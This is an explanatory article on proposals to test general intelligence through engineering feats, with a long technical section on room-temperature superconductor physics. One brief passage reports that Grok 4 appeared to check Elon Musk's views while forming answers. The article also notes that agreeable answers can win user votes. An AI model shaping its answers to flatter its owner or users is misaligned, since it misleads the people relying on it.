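# Engineering feats as a test of artificial general intelligence: superconductor, fusion plant, reusable rocket and humanoid robot

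## What does the engineering test of general intelligence say?

The engineering test of general intelligence is the proposal that an artificial intelligence (AI) system counts as generally intelligent only if it can solve hard engineering design problems. Its four examples are designing a room-temperature superconductor, a fusion power plant, a reusable rocket and a dextrous humanoid robot. The list has no single known author.

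Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with a broad range of abilities at about human level, unlike narrow AI. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* gives the example of a narrow system that predicts protein structures well but can't apply what it has learned to anything else. Definitions of AGI differ on which abilities count and whose level is the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the level of a well-educated adult. Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition, which appears in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires AI to surpass the smartest humans in every cognitive skill. A test that suits one of these definitions may be quite wrong for the other.

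Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans across most fields. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that American official documents now call AI in general "Super Intelligence", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Trump Addresses United Nations*. The US standards agency, NIST, has also put that heading on its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017). Neither use refers to ASI as defined here.

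In the strongest form of the engineering test, an AI receives the software that engineers use and a goal that an engineering company might accept as a contract, such as a rocket that carries ten tonnes to orbit and returns its booster intact. The AI must produce a design package, which means the drawings, specifications, analyses and manufacturing instructions from which other people could build the thing. Other people then build it and test it. This step is physical validation, as opposed to simulation or expert review.

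These feats would test general intelligence, rather than just skill at rockets, because each one requires solving many different kinds of problems together. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Neema, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who must reason about heat, structure, electricity and control all at once, often with incomplete data and changing goals. For example, thickening a tank wall for safety makes the rocket heavier, so it needs more fuel, which requires a bigger tank. An AI that can work through thousands of such trade-offs and produce a working machine is probably not just repeating something it read. If it can't, it lacks an ability that human engineers have, at least collectively.

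A design package also contains much more than a picture. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, can create an animated car transmission in the design programs FreeCAD and Blender (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). An animation shows gears turning, but a design package for the same transmission would have to give the steel, heat treatment, tolerances and load calculations. Physical validation would mean running the gearbox until something broke.

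### How it differs from an exam

Most measurements of AI rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the most common kind, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes as its standard case, the tasks are questions scored against an answer key. People use the score as evidence for a broader claim, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, calls the strength of that evidence construct validity. Exams designed for humans have poor construct validity when given to AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that tests such as the bar exam can't distinguish an AI that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. Part of the problem is contamination, which means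 that a test's answers, or close variants of them, appear in an AI's training data or search results.

Engineering design problems have no single right answer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that holds a stirred tank at the right temperature, which infinitely many designs could do. The paper's benchmark, EngDesign, therefore runs each proposed design through a simulator to check whether it meets the requirements. It has 101 tasks from nine fields of engineering. EngDesign is only a limited step toward the engineering test, because each task comes with a prompt that states the requirements and a working reference design that proves the task is possible. Neema and colleagues call a problem closed-world when someone has bounded the choices like this, and open-world when the engineer must also work out what needs checking. They also point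 out that most engineering software can predict how a given design will perform but can't work backward from the desired performance to a design. The four feats are open-world problems that require working backward in this way, and for some of them nobody has a reference design.

Exams do have the advantage of containing many questions, while building one rocket provides only one data point. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a broad suite of tasks in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They warn that an AI given the same complex task several times can produce wildly different results.

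### Necessary, sufficient, or just good evidence

Three claims about the engineering test are easily confused. The first is that passing is necessary for AGI, so a system that fails is not AGI. The second is that passing is sufficient, so a system that passes is AGI whatever else it can't do. The third is only that passing is good evidence of AGI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives an example of a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. By the traditional definition, Cockneys are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells. Most conditions are not both. The bare proposal uses "only if", so its supporters are committed only to necessity. Someone who accepts it can still deny that an AI that designs an excellent rocket is AGI.

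To distinguish the claims, suppose that 1,000 AI systems are each asked for a reusable rocket, and that 100 of them have general intelligence and 900 do not.

Suppose all 100 general systems succeed, but so do 810 of the other 900, because specialised software turns out to be able to design rockets. Passing is then necessary for being general, so any system that fails can be ruled out. But passing raises the probability that a system is general only slightly, from 10% to 11%, because just 100 of the 910 systems that pass are general.

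Now suppose that only 20 of the general systems pass and none of the others do. Passing is then sufficient to show that a system is general, but it is far from necessary. We learn little from a failure, since 80 of the 980 systems that fail, or about 8%, are general.

Finally, suppose that 50 of the general systems and 9 of the others pass. Passing is then neither necessary nor sufficient for being general, but it is still very good evidence, since 50 of the 59 systems that pass (85%) are general.

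What drives these results is the likelihood ratio, the chance that a general system passes divided by the chance that a system without generality passes:

P(pass | general) / P(pass | not general)

In the rocket example, the ratio is about 1.1 when passing is only necessary and 50 when it is only evidence. When passing is sufficient, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no limit. A sufficient condition is therefore always good evidence too, provided that anything ever meets it. Apart from this link, the claims are independent, and an argument for one is not an argument for another.

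At least one company is trying to build specialised software that might pass the test. Jeff Bezos has described what his company Project Prometheus is building as an "Artificial General Engineer", and Financial Express, in *Why Jeff Bezos is betting on the Artificial General Engineer, not AGI*, reports that he distinguishes it from AGI. He compares it to a very advanced version of computer-aided design software. If something like that worked, it might produce an excellent rocket and be hopeless at most other things people do, in which case passing the test would not be sufficient for general intelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

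### Four feats, four different problems

The four feats are very different. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but the known ones need either great cold or enormous pressure, so the feat is to find a material that superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure. A fusion plant would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. A reusable rocket returns able to fly again, and a dextrous humanoid robot has a roughly human body with hands that can do what human hands do.

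| Feat | Where humans stand | Kind of problem | Awkwardness as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature superconductor | Nobody has a confirmed example, and there may be none to find | Discovery of a material | A perfect designer could fail |
| Fusion power plant | The basic physics is known; nobody has built a plant | Getting many demanding subsystems to work together for years | Physical validation is slow and very expensive |
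| Reusable rocket | Already flying | Meeting a known goal with thin margins | Much about existing rockets is in print, so contamination is a worry |
| Dextrous humanoid robot | Humanoids exist but lack human dexterity | Designing a body and its control together | A good hand with bad software looks like a bad hand |

The superconductor differs from the other three feats because there may be no material that can meet a specification for superconductivity at room temperature, so "design" only loosely describes the task. An engineer who writes a specification for a rocket can be fairly confident that some design meets it, since other rockets have met similar ones.

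### What the bare proposal leaves open

The engineering test as stated leaves at least five things undecided. Even if each had only two possible answers, there would be at least 32 different tests.

The difficulty of the test depends on how many of the four feats the AI must manage. If it must manage all of them, and no room-temperature superconductor can exist, then no AI will ever count as AGI, however capable it is. That would be a strange conclusion to draw from a fact about materials. If one feat is enough, a sensible AI would choose the rocket, where it has the most existing work to copy. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a precedent for a threshold between these two. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and proposed to treat success at eight as strong evidence, though not proof,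 of generality.

Another question is whether a design on paper is enough or the AI must deliver a working machine. Most recent definitions of AGI don't require a body. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Levels of AGI, a grading scheme that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, treats physical ability as adding to a system's generality without being required for it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills because they want to measure mental rather than physical ability. So it would be odd to require the AI to do the physical construction itself. But letting it order tests and read the results seems fairer than limiting it to work on paper. Human rocket engineers build prototypes, watch them fail and change the drawings, so an AI that had to get everything right without a single test result would face a harder task than any human team does.

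People can turn the bolts in these tests, but it is a problem if they supply judgement. If an engineer looks at the AI's fourth attempt and points out that the fuel pump will shake itself apart, it is no longer clear who designed the rocket. IEEE cites one assessment that current AI systems still depend on people to formulate problems for them, and formulating problems is a large part of engineering. As for help from software, Neema and colleagues do expect an AI engineer to use simulation tools, as human engineers do. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system whole, with its built-in tools, though they acknowledge that the surrounding software then deserves part of the credit.

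The difficulty of the test depends heavily on how much time and money the AI gets. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes the term "human-level" for specifying no fixed budget of resources, and that criticism applies fully to these engineering feats. An AI that may crash a thousand prototypes is taking a much easier test than one that gets two. The natural remedy is a human-team baseline, meaning what a team of human engineers achieves on the same problem with the same time, money and tools. Burnell and colleagues ask for similarly matched conditions in their own, much smaller tasks. Such a comparison is at least conceivable for a rocket, but no human team has yet completed a fusion plant that could serve as a baseline.

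The hardest choice is whom to compare the AI with. Definitions of AGI nearly always refer to individual people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the Levels of AGI, which rate a general system "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The Turing-AGI Test, described in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026), compares the AI with one skilled professional over several days of work at a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that their definition does not mean the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people. But no skilled professional has ever designed a fusion plant alone; organisations do that, with hundreds or thousands of specialists.

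An AI that did all of a rocket company's design work by itself would go well beyond many definitions of AGI. Thompson (2024), in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, defines AGI as performance at the level of the median human and ASI as expert performance in practically any field. By those definitions, a system with the skills of every department in the company looks much closer to ASI. A test for AGI in the ordinary sense could use a smaller task that one good engineer might finish in a few months, such as designing a landing leg or a valve. That would be a much fairer comparison with a person, but it would no longer be any of the four feats.

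## Who has proposed tests of this kind, and for what reasons?

The list of four feats has no known author, so it makes sense to treat them as examples of a kind of test in which an AI attempts a difficult real-world task and passes if the result works. Several well-known people have proposed such tests, but they disagree widely about how difficult the task should be.

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested an early and very modest test, in which a machine enters a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It would have to find the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use the coffee maker. Almost any adult can do this, but it is hard for a robot because every kitchen is different. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also wanted AGI to do real work, and proposed two test cases, a robot that cares for an elderly person at home and a planner that organises services such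 as a hospital ward.

An AI could pass the coffee test and still be unable to design a coffee maker, and the same gap between using and designing a machine appears with humanoid robots. In July 2026, Thompson put progress toward AGI at 98% in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, citing Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body. He was giving credit for operating a humanoid, which is a different skill from designing one, something very few people can do.

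### Musk's rocket questions

Elon Musk has come closest to proposing the engineering test. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he said that you can't call anything AGI "until it's solved at least one fundamental question", according to a transcript on Readwise. He argued that humans have solved many such questions, so a computer that can't solve even one is not as good as humans. He asked where the AI's solution was to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

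If this rule were applied to people, it would deny general intelligence to nearly everyone, including most physicists, because humanity has solved many fundamental questions but almost no individual has solved one. Musk called it "one key threshold", which suggests a necessary condition. That condition is reasonable for matching humanity as a whole, but not for matching a person.

AI may already have met the condition. Thompson records that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when you place n points on a flat surface. Mathematicians had believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement, which would make the number of pairs grow only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, and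 the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. It is unclear whether this was a "fundamental question" in Musk's sense, which is harder to judge than whether a rocket reached orbit.

In the same 2023 talk, Musk complained that if you asked the most advanced AIs how to design a better rocket engine, or how to use electrochemistry to build a better battery, "you just get nonsense". He thought the field was missing something big. Ten megawatts of computer chips, he said, couldn't write a better novel than a good human, whose higher thinking uses about ten watts.

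By April 2025 Musk was using the same two engineering subjects to advertise. Buntz (2025), in *Musk teases Grok 3.5, AI model that reasons from ‘first principles’*, reported his claim that xAI's next model could answer questions about rocket engines and electrochemistry with answers that "simply don't exist on the Internet". Buntz remarked that proof would have to come from neutral tests rather than tweets. Social Media Today reported that, after xAI launched Grok 4 in July, Musk wrote that it was the first AI in his experience to solve difficult engineering questions whose answers were neither online nor in books. Outsiders can't check such a claim without seeing the questions and the answers.

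At the Grok 4 launch, Musk said that "the ultimate test for an AI is reality" (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*). His examples included improving the design of a car or a rocket and seeing whether it works. This is very nearly the engineering test, but Musk did not say that an AI that fails it is not AGI. He also said that he would be shocked if Grok had not discovered new technologies by the end of 2026, and that it would almost certainly discover new physics within two years.

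Musk has an enormous commercial interest in AI, rockets and humanoid robots. His rocket company, SpaceX, now includes xAI. The Ringer (2026) reports that he owned 46% of SpaceX when it listed its shares in June 2026, and that its value soon reached $2.1 trillion, which makes his stake worth nearly $1 trillion. He also plans to put Grok into Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). He expects Tesla to be one of the first companies to reach AGI and probably the first to give it a humanoid form (Molla, *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*). Molla adds that Musk had predicted about two years earlier that AGI would arrive within two years.

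Two of the four feats, the reusable rocket and the humanoid robot, are things Musk's companies build. He presumably knows much more about building rockets than most people who comment on AI, and SpaceX has the equipment to test an AI-designed engine. But if the same company owns both the AI and the rocket, it is judging its own work.

### The Einstein test

In The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes testing an AI by training it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive something like general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. If it can, he says, "that would be AGI". Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* reports that he made the remark in an interview at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February 2026.

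The cutoff date is meant to keep general relativity out of the AI's training data. Any current AI has read thousands of explanations of the theory, so producing the equations wouldn't show that it could have discovered them. An AI with a library from 1911 would know special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. It would also know that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. It could also read Einstein's 1911 paper, which predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, but by only half the correct amount.

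Judges could easily grade this test because they already know the right answer. They could check whether the AI's equations produce the missing 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit and twice the Newtonian bending of starlight. Nobody would have to build anything, which is a big advantage over a test that requires a fusion plant.

Training the AI would be harder. Modern models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, so a failure might only mean that the AI had too little to read. One mislabelled book from 1920 could also ruin the experiment. A similar cutoff could work for engineering. Researchers could give an AI only what people knew in 2010 and ask it for a booster that can land after launching a satellite.

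Hassabis's wording makes the Einstein test a sufficient condition for AGI, whereas Musk's threshold in 2023 was a necessary one. Read literally, it would mean that an AI that derived general relativity but could not plan a holiday was AGI. Hassabis probably doesn't believe that, since he also complained that current systems lack consistent ability across all domains and sometimes fail at simple mathematics. He seems to be interested mainly in invention. In another interview he pointed out that AI can play the board game Go as well as a world champion, and asked whether it could have invented Go.

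The engineering test requires somewhat less of that kind of invention. Someone who orders a reusable rocket has already decided that it is worth having and said what it must carry, whereas Einstein had to notice that gravity needed a new theory before he could find one. But building the rocket also requires getting thousands of parts to work together, which Einstein didn't have to do.

Musk reportedly replied that Hassabis was describing ASI. If so, Musk has lowered his standard for AGI considerably. In 2023 he expected an AGI to solve at least one fundamental question, and he named the nature of gravity as an area with many unresolved ones. Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 would surely have met that standard.

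Hassabis has his own interest in such a test. His company, Google DeepMind, sells AI models, and he won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024 for work on predicting protein structures with AI. A test based on scientific discovery suits a company with that history. He can also cite a very demanding test to deny that a competitor has reached AGI, although it equally rules out his own models for now.

### Companies that want to build the engineer

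Other people make engineering ability the goal itself. P-1 AI, the San Francisco company of former Airbus chief technology officer Paul Eremenko, wants to build what it calls engineering AGI. It treats this as a specialised form of AGI that can handle a broad range of problems in designing physical systems and their controllers. Such an AI should know engineering facts and methods, use engineers' tools, understand industrial components, and apply ideas from one kind of design to another. The definition excludes software engineering because P-1 AI expects other AI agents to write the code. The company has also published a framework for evaluating such systems.

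Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus has a similar aim with its "artificial general engineer". Bezos also owns a rocket company, Blue Origin, which would be a natural customer.

Both companies want to sell engineering work, so they gain if customers and investors come to see engineering as the ability that matters most. Calling their AI "general" probably also helps them raise money. But a manufacturer that buys an AI engineer doesn't need it to be good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

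### Thompson's checklist

Some people would say the four feats require more than AGI. Thompson, an AI analyst, keeps a list of 50 indicators of artificial superintelligence (ASI). None of the four feats appears on it by name, but several items are similar.

| Feat | Nearest items on Thompson's list | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature superconductor | New computing materials "beyond silicon" | The material need not be a superconductor |
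| Fusion power plant | A new type of energy, first discovered and then harnessed | Physicists discovered fusion long ago, so only the harnessing is left |
| Reusable rocket | A new and "previously unrecognizable" type of transport | Everyone can recognise a rocket |
| Dextrous humanoid robot | A million autonomous humanoids in workplaces, a million in homes, then a billion in homes | The items count robots in use, whoever designed them |

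Fusion is the clearest match, because Thompson counts AI research on fusion reactors toward harnessing a new type of energy. Building an ordinary reusable rocket would apparently not earn a mark.

The list also shows how a test based on feats can become too lenient. Thompson marks an indicator as partially achieved when there is "material progress" toward it, which can include a funded programme. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order to start the Genesis Mission, a government project that applies AI to science. Thompson counted this as progress on 20 of the 50 indicators, including engineering a new state of matter and colonising another planet. Thompson says that such a mark does not mean the goal is close, but the engineering test would be worthless if it gave marks for funding rather than for a rocket that flies.

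### Ordinary work instead

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI companies, proposed a contrasting test at the start of 2026. His Turing-AGI Test compares an AI with a skilled professional over several days of computer work. A judge designs the work, which might include training for a call centre job and then doing it.

Ng starts from what he thinks the public means by AGI, which is computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. By that definition, a fusion plant is a strange test, since hardly any knowledge workers could design one.

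Ng's test shares some advantages with the engineering test. The judge can invent new tasks, so the AI can't pass by memorising answers, and the tasks resemble work that somebody would pay for. But a person decides whether the AI did well, which is a more lenient standard than whether a rocket engine works.

### The case for testing AI this way

One reason to prefer feats is that exams saturate. Scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. On GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions, Buntz reports 75.4% for Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Thompson reports 91.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. A much better model could now gain fewer than nine points. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across hundreds of subjects, is also approaching saturation. The strongest version of Grok 4 solved just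 over half of its text-based problems in July 2025, and Thompson reports 74.2% for Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

Engineering tests have no maximum score. Once an AI has designed a rocket that carries ten tonnes, a customer can ask for one that carries twelve at the same cost, without knowing how to build it. An exam writer can also write harder questions but has to know the answers, which gets difficult when the AI knows more than the exam writer.

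A second argument is that an AI can't memorise a design that doesn't exist. No book contains complete drawings of a working fusion power plant. The argument is strong for the superconductor and the fusion plant but much weaker for the rocket.

Memorisation is hard to rule out even for questions with no published answer. Buntz mentions an unconfirmed rumour that xAI trained Grok 3.5 partly on private material from SpaceX and Tesla. If that were true, Grok could be repeating what SpaceX's engineers had written even when its answers about rocket engines appear nowhere on the internet. Musk's claim that the answers weren't online or in books would then be correct, but poor evidence of original reasoning.

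It is also easy to mistake an old result for a new one. Thompson describes 48 AI agents that searched laser scans of the Mexican jungle and found what looked like an unrecorded Maya site. Mexico's national institute for archaeology, the natural place to ask, had no record of it either. But a 2025 paper had already mapped the site, so Thompson withdrew the claim to have discovered it. The agents seem to have missed the paper rather than copied it, so finding the site was still a real achievement.

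Musk's favourite argument is that flattery can't change how nature behaves. In his words, "physics is a law" and everything else is a recommendation. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, which ranks models by blind user votes, a confident and agreeable answer can win even if it is wrong. Social Media Today noticed that Grok 4 seemed to check Musk's views while working out its answers. Agreeing with him might please him, but it won't prevent a fuel pump from failing because of vibration.

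This argument is right about the engine, because a test firing can show that it produces the promised thrust. But people still have to decide how much of the design came from the AI and whether the promised thrust was ambitious, since a firing can't show either. A company that wants to announce AGI has good reason to decide these questions generously.

Finally, the results are useful in themselves. In 2023 Musk questioned the value of an AI that nobody could use. A cheap fusion plant would be valuable even if the AI that designed it were incompetent at everything else, whereas a perfect exam score is valuable mainly as a sign of some other ability. This is a very good reason to set AI such tasks, but it has little to do with generality. Thompson makes this distinction by listing a result from MatterGen, a Microsoft system, as an example of "Narrow Superintelligence only". MatterGen generated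 the structure of a new material containing tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and chemists then made the material, which matched the prediction.

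## What would an AI have to do to design a room-temperature superconductor?

An AI would have to name a material that nobody has made, give a recipe for it and correctly predict how it will behave. AI can occasionally do this for properties that are much easier to design for than room-temperature superconductivity. When asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to squeezing) of 200 gigapascals, MatterGen proposed a tantalum compound, and chemists measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals.

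*The preface* (Zhang, Mao and Xie, 2024) defines a superconductor by two properties: it has no electrical resistance, and it pushes magnetic fields out of its interior. Each superconductor has these properties only below its own critical temperature, or Tc. Physicists give Tc in kelvins (K), which are the same size as Celsius degrees but start from absolute zero, so room temperature is about 293 K. Mercury, the first known superconductor, has a Tc of 4.2 K.

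A material with a Tc above 293 K would need no refrigeration. MRI scanners keep their superconducting wires in liquid helium, inside what Chemical Processing's *AI Accelerates Search For Higher-Temperature Superconductors* calls "essentially a fancy thermos". Needing high pressure is an even bigger problem than needing cold. A material that needs a million atmospheres exists only as a speck between the tips of two diamonds. AZoM's *Scientists Reveal Structural Secrets of Superconductors at Near Room Temperatures* describes samples 10 to 20 micrometres across, much narrower than a human hair. The feat specifies ordinary (ambient) pressure because nobody can build a power line from such a material.

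### Records and false alarms

The record Tc at ambient pressure is 151 K, reported by Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. They used Hg-1223, a compound of mercury, barium, calcium, copper and oxygen whose Tc of 133 K had been the record since 1993. Squeezing Hg-1223 raises its Tc, but the gain normally disappears when the pressure is released. The team squeezed a sample to 18.9 gigapascals (one gigapascal is about 10,000 atmospheres), which raised its Tc to 158 K. They then released the pressure very quickly at 4.2 K, and the sample kept most of the gain.

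The record is fragile. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that the improved state lasts at least about three days at 77 K, but when the team warmed one sample to room temperature, its Tc fell from 147 K to 143 K. Another sample seemed to superconduct at 172 K, but the team could not reproduce the result. Science News (2026) notes that the study did not confirm zero resistance, though it calls the findings credible given what physicists already know about Hg-1223.

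The remaining gap is 142 K. The record has risen by only 18 K in the 33 years since 1993, and at that rate closing the gap would take another 260 years, though such extrapolations have been unreliable in the past. Physics Today's *The quest for room temperature superconductivity in hydrides* describes a 1973 letter in which Bruce Friday extrapolated from past records at three degrees per decade and joked that superconductors would reach room temperature in 2840. In 1987 a copper compound reached 93 K, up from a record of about 23 K in 1974.

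Under enormous pressure, some materials superconduct at much higher temperatures. The highest Tc values all belong to hydrides, which are compounds of hydrogen with other elements. A lanthanum hydride superconducts above 260 K at nearly 200 gigapascals, and *Road to Room-Temperature Superconductivity* (2019) says that multiple experiments have confirmed its high Tc. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) claim a Tc of 298 K for a hydride of lanthanum and scandium at 260 gigapascals. They saw the resistance fall abruptly in four samples and reach zero in two, and a magnetic field lowered the Tc, as it should in a superconductor. They didn't check whether the material expels magnetic fields, because such tiny samples give very weak signals. If other laboratories confirm the result, a room-temperature superconductor already exists, though at a pressure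 of 2.6 million atmospheres.

Several claims of room-temperature superconductivity have been retracted or could not be reproduced. *Nature* retracted two such reports, one from 2020 about a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen and one from 2023 about lutetium hydride with added nitrogen. The best-known failure is LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. In 2023 researchers in South Korea announced that it superconducted at room temperature and ambient pressure, setting off what *Chemical Processing* describes as a frenzy among scientists and Silicon Valley investors. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result.

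LK-99 was easy to check because it needed no special pressure. The claim for lanthanum and scandium is much harder to check because few laboratories can reach 260 gigapascals. If an AI designed a material that met the specification, it would be as easy to check as LK-99, so replication by independent laboratories would be a natural way to test it.

### What the temperature depends on

Electrons normally repel each other. In a conventional superconductor, an electron passing through the crystal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly toward it, and this denser patch of positive charge attracts another electron. The two form a pair, and the pairs settle into a single quantum state in which current meets no resistance. Heat breaks up the pairs, so a high Tc requires a strong attraction.

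Since the attraction works through the movement of atoms, Tc depends on how the atoms vibrate. Physicists call these vibrations phonons. In 1975 Philip Allen and Robert Dynes published a formula that people still use to estimate Tc:

Tc = (w / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04(1 + L) / (L − m(1 + 0.62L)) ]

Here w is the average phonon frequency, expressed as a temperature in kelvins. L is the electron-phonon coupling, which measures how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons. The Coulomb term m represents the repulsion that remains between electrons, usually about 0.1.

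If L is 2 and m is 0.1, the top of the fraction is −1.04 × 3 = −3.12 and the bottom is 2 − 0.1 × 2.24 = 1.776, so the exponential is about 0.173. Dividing by 1.2 gives Tc = 0.144w. A Tc of 293 K therefore requires w to be about 2,040 K, or around 42 trillion vibrations per second.

A stronger coupling makes the job easier, with diminishing returns:

| Coupling L (with m = 0.1) | Tc as a fraction of w | w needed for 293 K |
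|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 4,200 K |
| 2 | 0.144 | 2,040 K |
| 3 | 0.180 | 1,630 K |
| 4 | 0.201 | 1,460 K |

The figures at the bottom of the table are rough because this version of the formula gives values that are too low when the coupling is strong. Allen and Dynes derived a different expression for couplings above 10, and Sadovskii (2024) starts from it in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in Eliashberg-McMillan theory*.

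Hydrides do so well because hydrogen atoms are light enough to provide the fast vibrations needed. An atom in a crystal behaves rather like a weight on a spring, and a lighter weight bounces faster. Frequency varies with the inverse square root of mass, so a hydrogen atom, with about a sixty-fourth of the mass of a copper atom, would vibrate about eight times as fast on the same spring. *Pressure-induced hydrogen-dominant high-temperature superconductors* (Mao, 2024) traces the search back to this reasoning, applied to metallic hydrogen more than half a century ago.

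An AI shouldn't simply look for light atoms and the strongest possible coupling, because strong coupling also softens the springs. If the coupling gets too strong, the atoms no longer return to their places when disturbed, and the crystal rearranges itself into another structure, which may not superconduct well or at all. *Fundamental limits on the electron-phonon coupling and superconducting Tc* (Semenok, Altshuler and Yuzbashyan, 2024) uses this instability to explain why nobody has observed a coupling above about 4. A designer can't choose w and L separately, because the same atoms and electrons determine both.

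The formula also doesn't cover the cuprates, the family of copper compounds that includes Hg-1223. They are unconventional superconductors, and after about four decades physicists still have no widely accepted theory of what pairs their electrons. A cuprate holds the temperature record at ambient pressure. To beat that record by design, an AI would have to find such a theory or work without one.

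The obvious alternative is to learn from measurements. *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction* (2026) describes software that collects measured values for thousands of materials and uses them to predict others. *Machine learning reveals common features of unconventional superconductors with high transition temperatures* (2026) looks for features that the best unconventional superconductors share. But no material in such data superconducts anywhere near room temperature at ambient pressure, so a model would have to make correct predictions about materials quite unlike those it was trained on.

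### Does physics allow it?

Physicists have found no law that rules out room-temperature superconductivity. Prasankumar, Julian and colleagues make the fullest recent case for optimism in their research agenda, *The path to room-temperature superconductivity* (March 2026). They point out that superconductivity, which physicists once thought rare and delicate, occurs in so many materials that it is almost a generic property of nonmagnetic metals. They also argue that the hydrides need pressure only to hold their atoms in the right arrangement, and that the high Tc would remain if something else could hold them there.

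Other physicists have estimated an upper limit on Tc from fundamental constants of nature. According to *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (Trachenko, Monserrat and Hutcheon, 2024), these constants limit the frequency at which atoms can vibrate in any solid or liquid. Since Tc scales with that frequency, they also limit Tc, to a value on the order of 100 to 1,000 K. *Fundamental physical constants, operation of physical phenomena and entropy increase* (2024) gives the last step of the calculation, which is to multiply the highest possible frequency by a factor between 0.1 and 0.2. The factor of 0.144 in the worked example is within this range.

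Room temperature is well within that very wide range, but a ceiling of 1,000 K doesn't mean that any material gets close to it. Semenok and colleagues conclude that room-temperature superconductivity is feasible, but only in hydrogen compounds. If they are right, an AI relying on the phonon mechanism could ignore every candidate without hydrogen.

None of this shows that a suitable material exists at ambient pressure, and nobody yet knows whether one does. Even the materials predicted to superconduct at that pressure usually fall well short of room temperature. *Predicted high-Tc superconductivity above 130 K in metastable cubic MH4 compounds* (2025) describes hydrides that would roughly match the old cuprate record if anyone could make them. A fund managed by the company Intellectual Ventures sponsored the more optimistic *The path to room-temperature superconductivity*, three of its authors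 work at the company, and the paper declares several related patents and patent applications. These interests don't make the physics wrong, but they are a reason not to treat the lack of a known physical law against room-temperature superconductivity as a forecast that someone will achieve it.

### From candidates to a sample

A search for a new superconductor has roughly five stages: generating candidate crystals, calculating which are stable, predicting their Tc, making the best ones and measuring them. AI is extremely good at the early stages but has achieved much less in the later ones.

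Generating candidate materials is now easy. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. MatterGen goes further by starting from a desired property. Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025) did something similar for superconductors in *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates images, on a large database of crystals and then on 7,183 superconductors with calculated properties. Several rounds of screening left 773 candidates with a calculated Tc above 5 K, a threshold barely warmer than liquid helium.

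Prasankumar and colleagues note that these searches are also mostly limited to compounds of three elements or fewer, because the calculations get exponentially harder with each element and each extra atom in the crystal's repeating unit. A search with that limit would never have found the current record holder, Hg-1223, which has five elements.

The next difficulty is stability. A crystal is dynamically stable if its atoms return to their places after a small nudge. It is thermodynamically stable if the same atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming another crystal or a mixture of several. Diamond is dynamically stable but not thermodynamically stable, since graphite has slightly lower energy. Physicists call materials like diamond, which last anyway, metastable.

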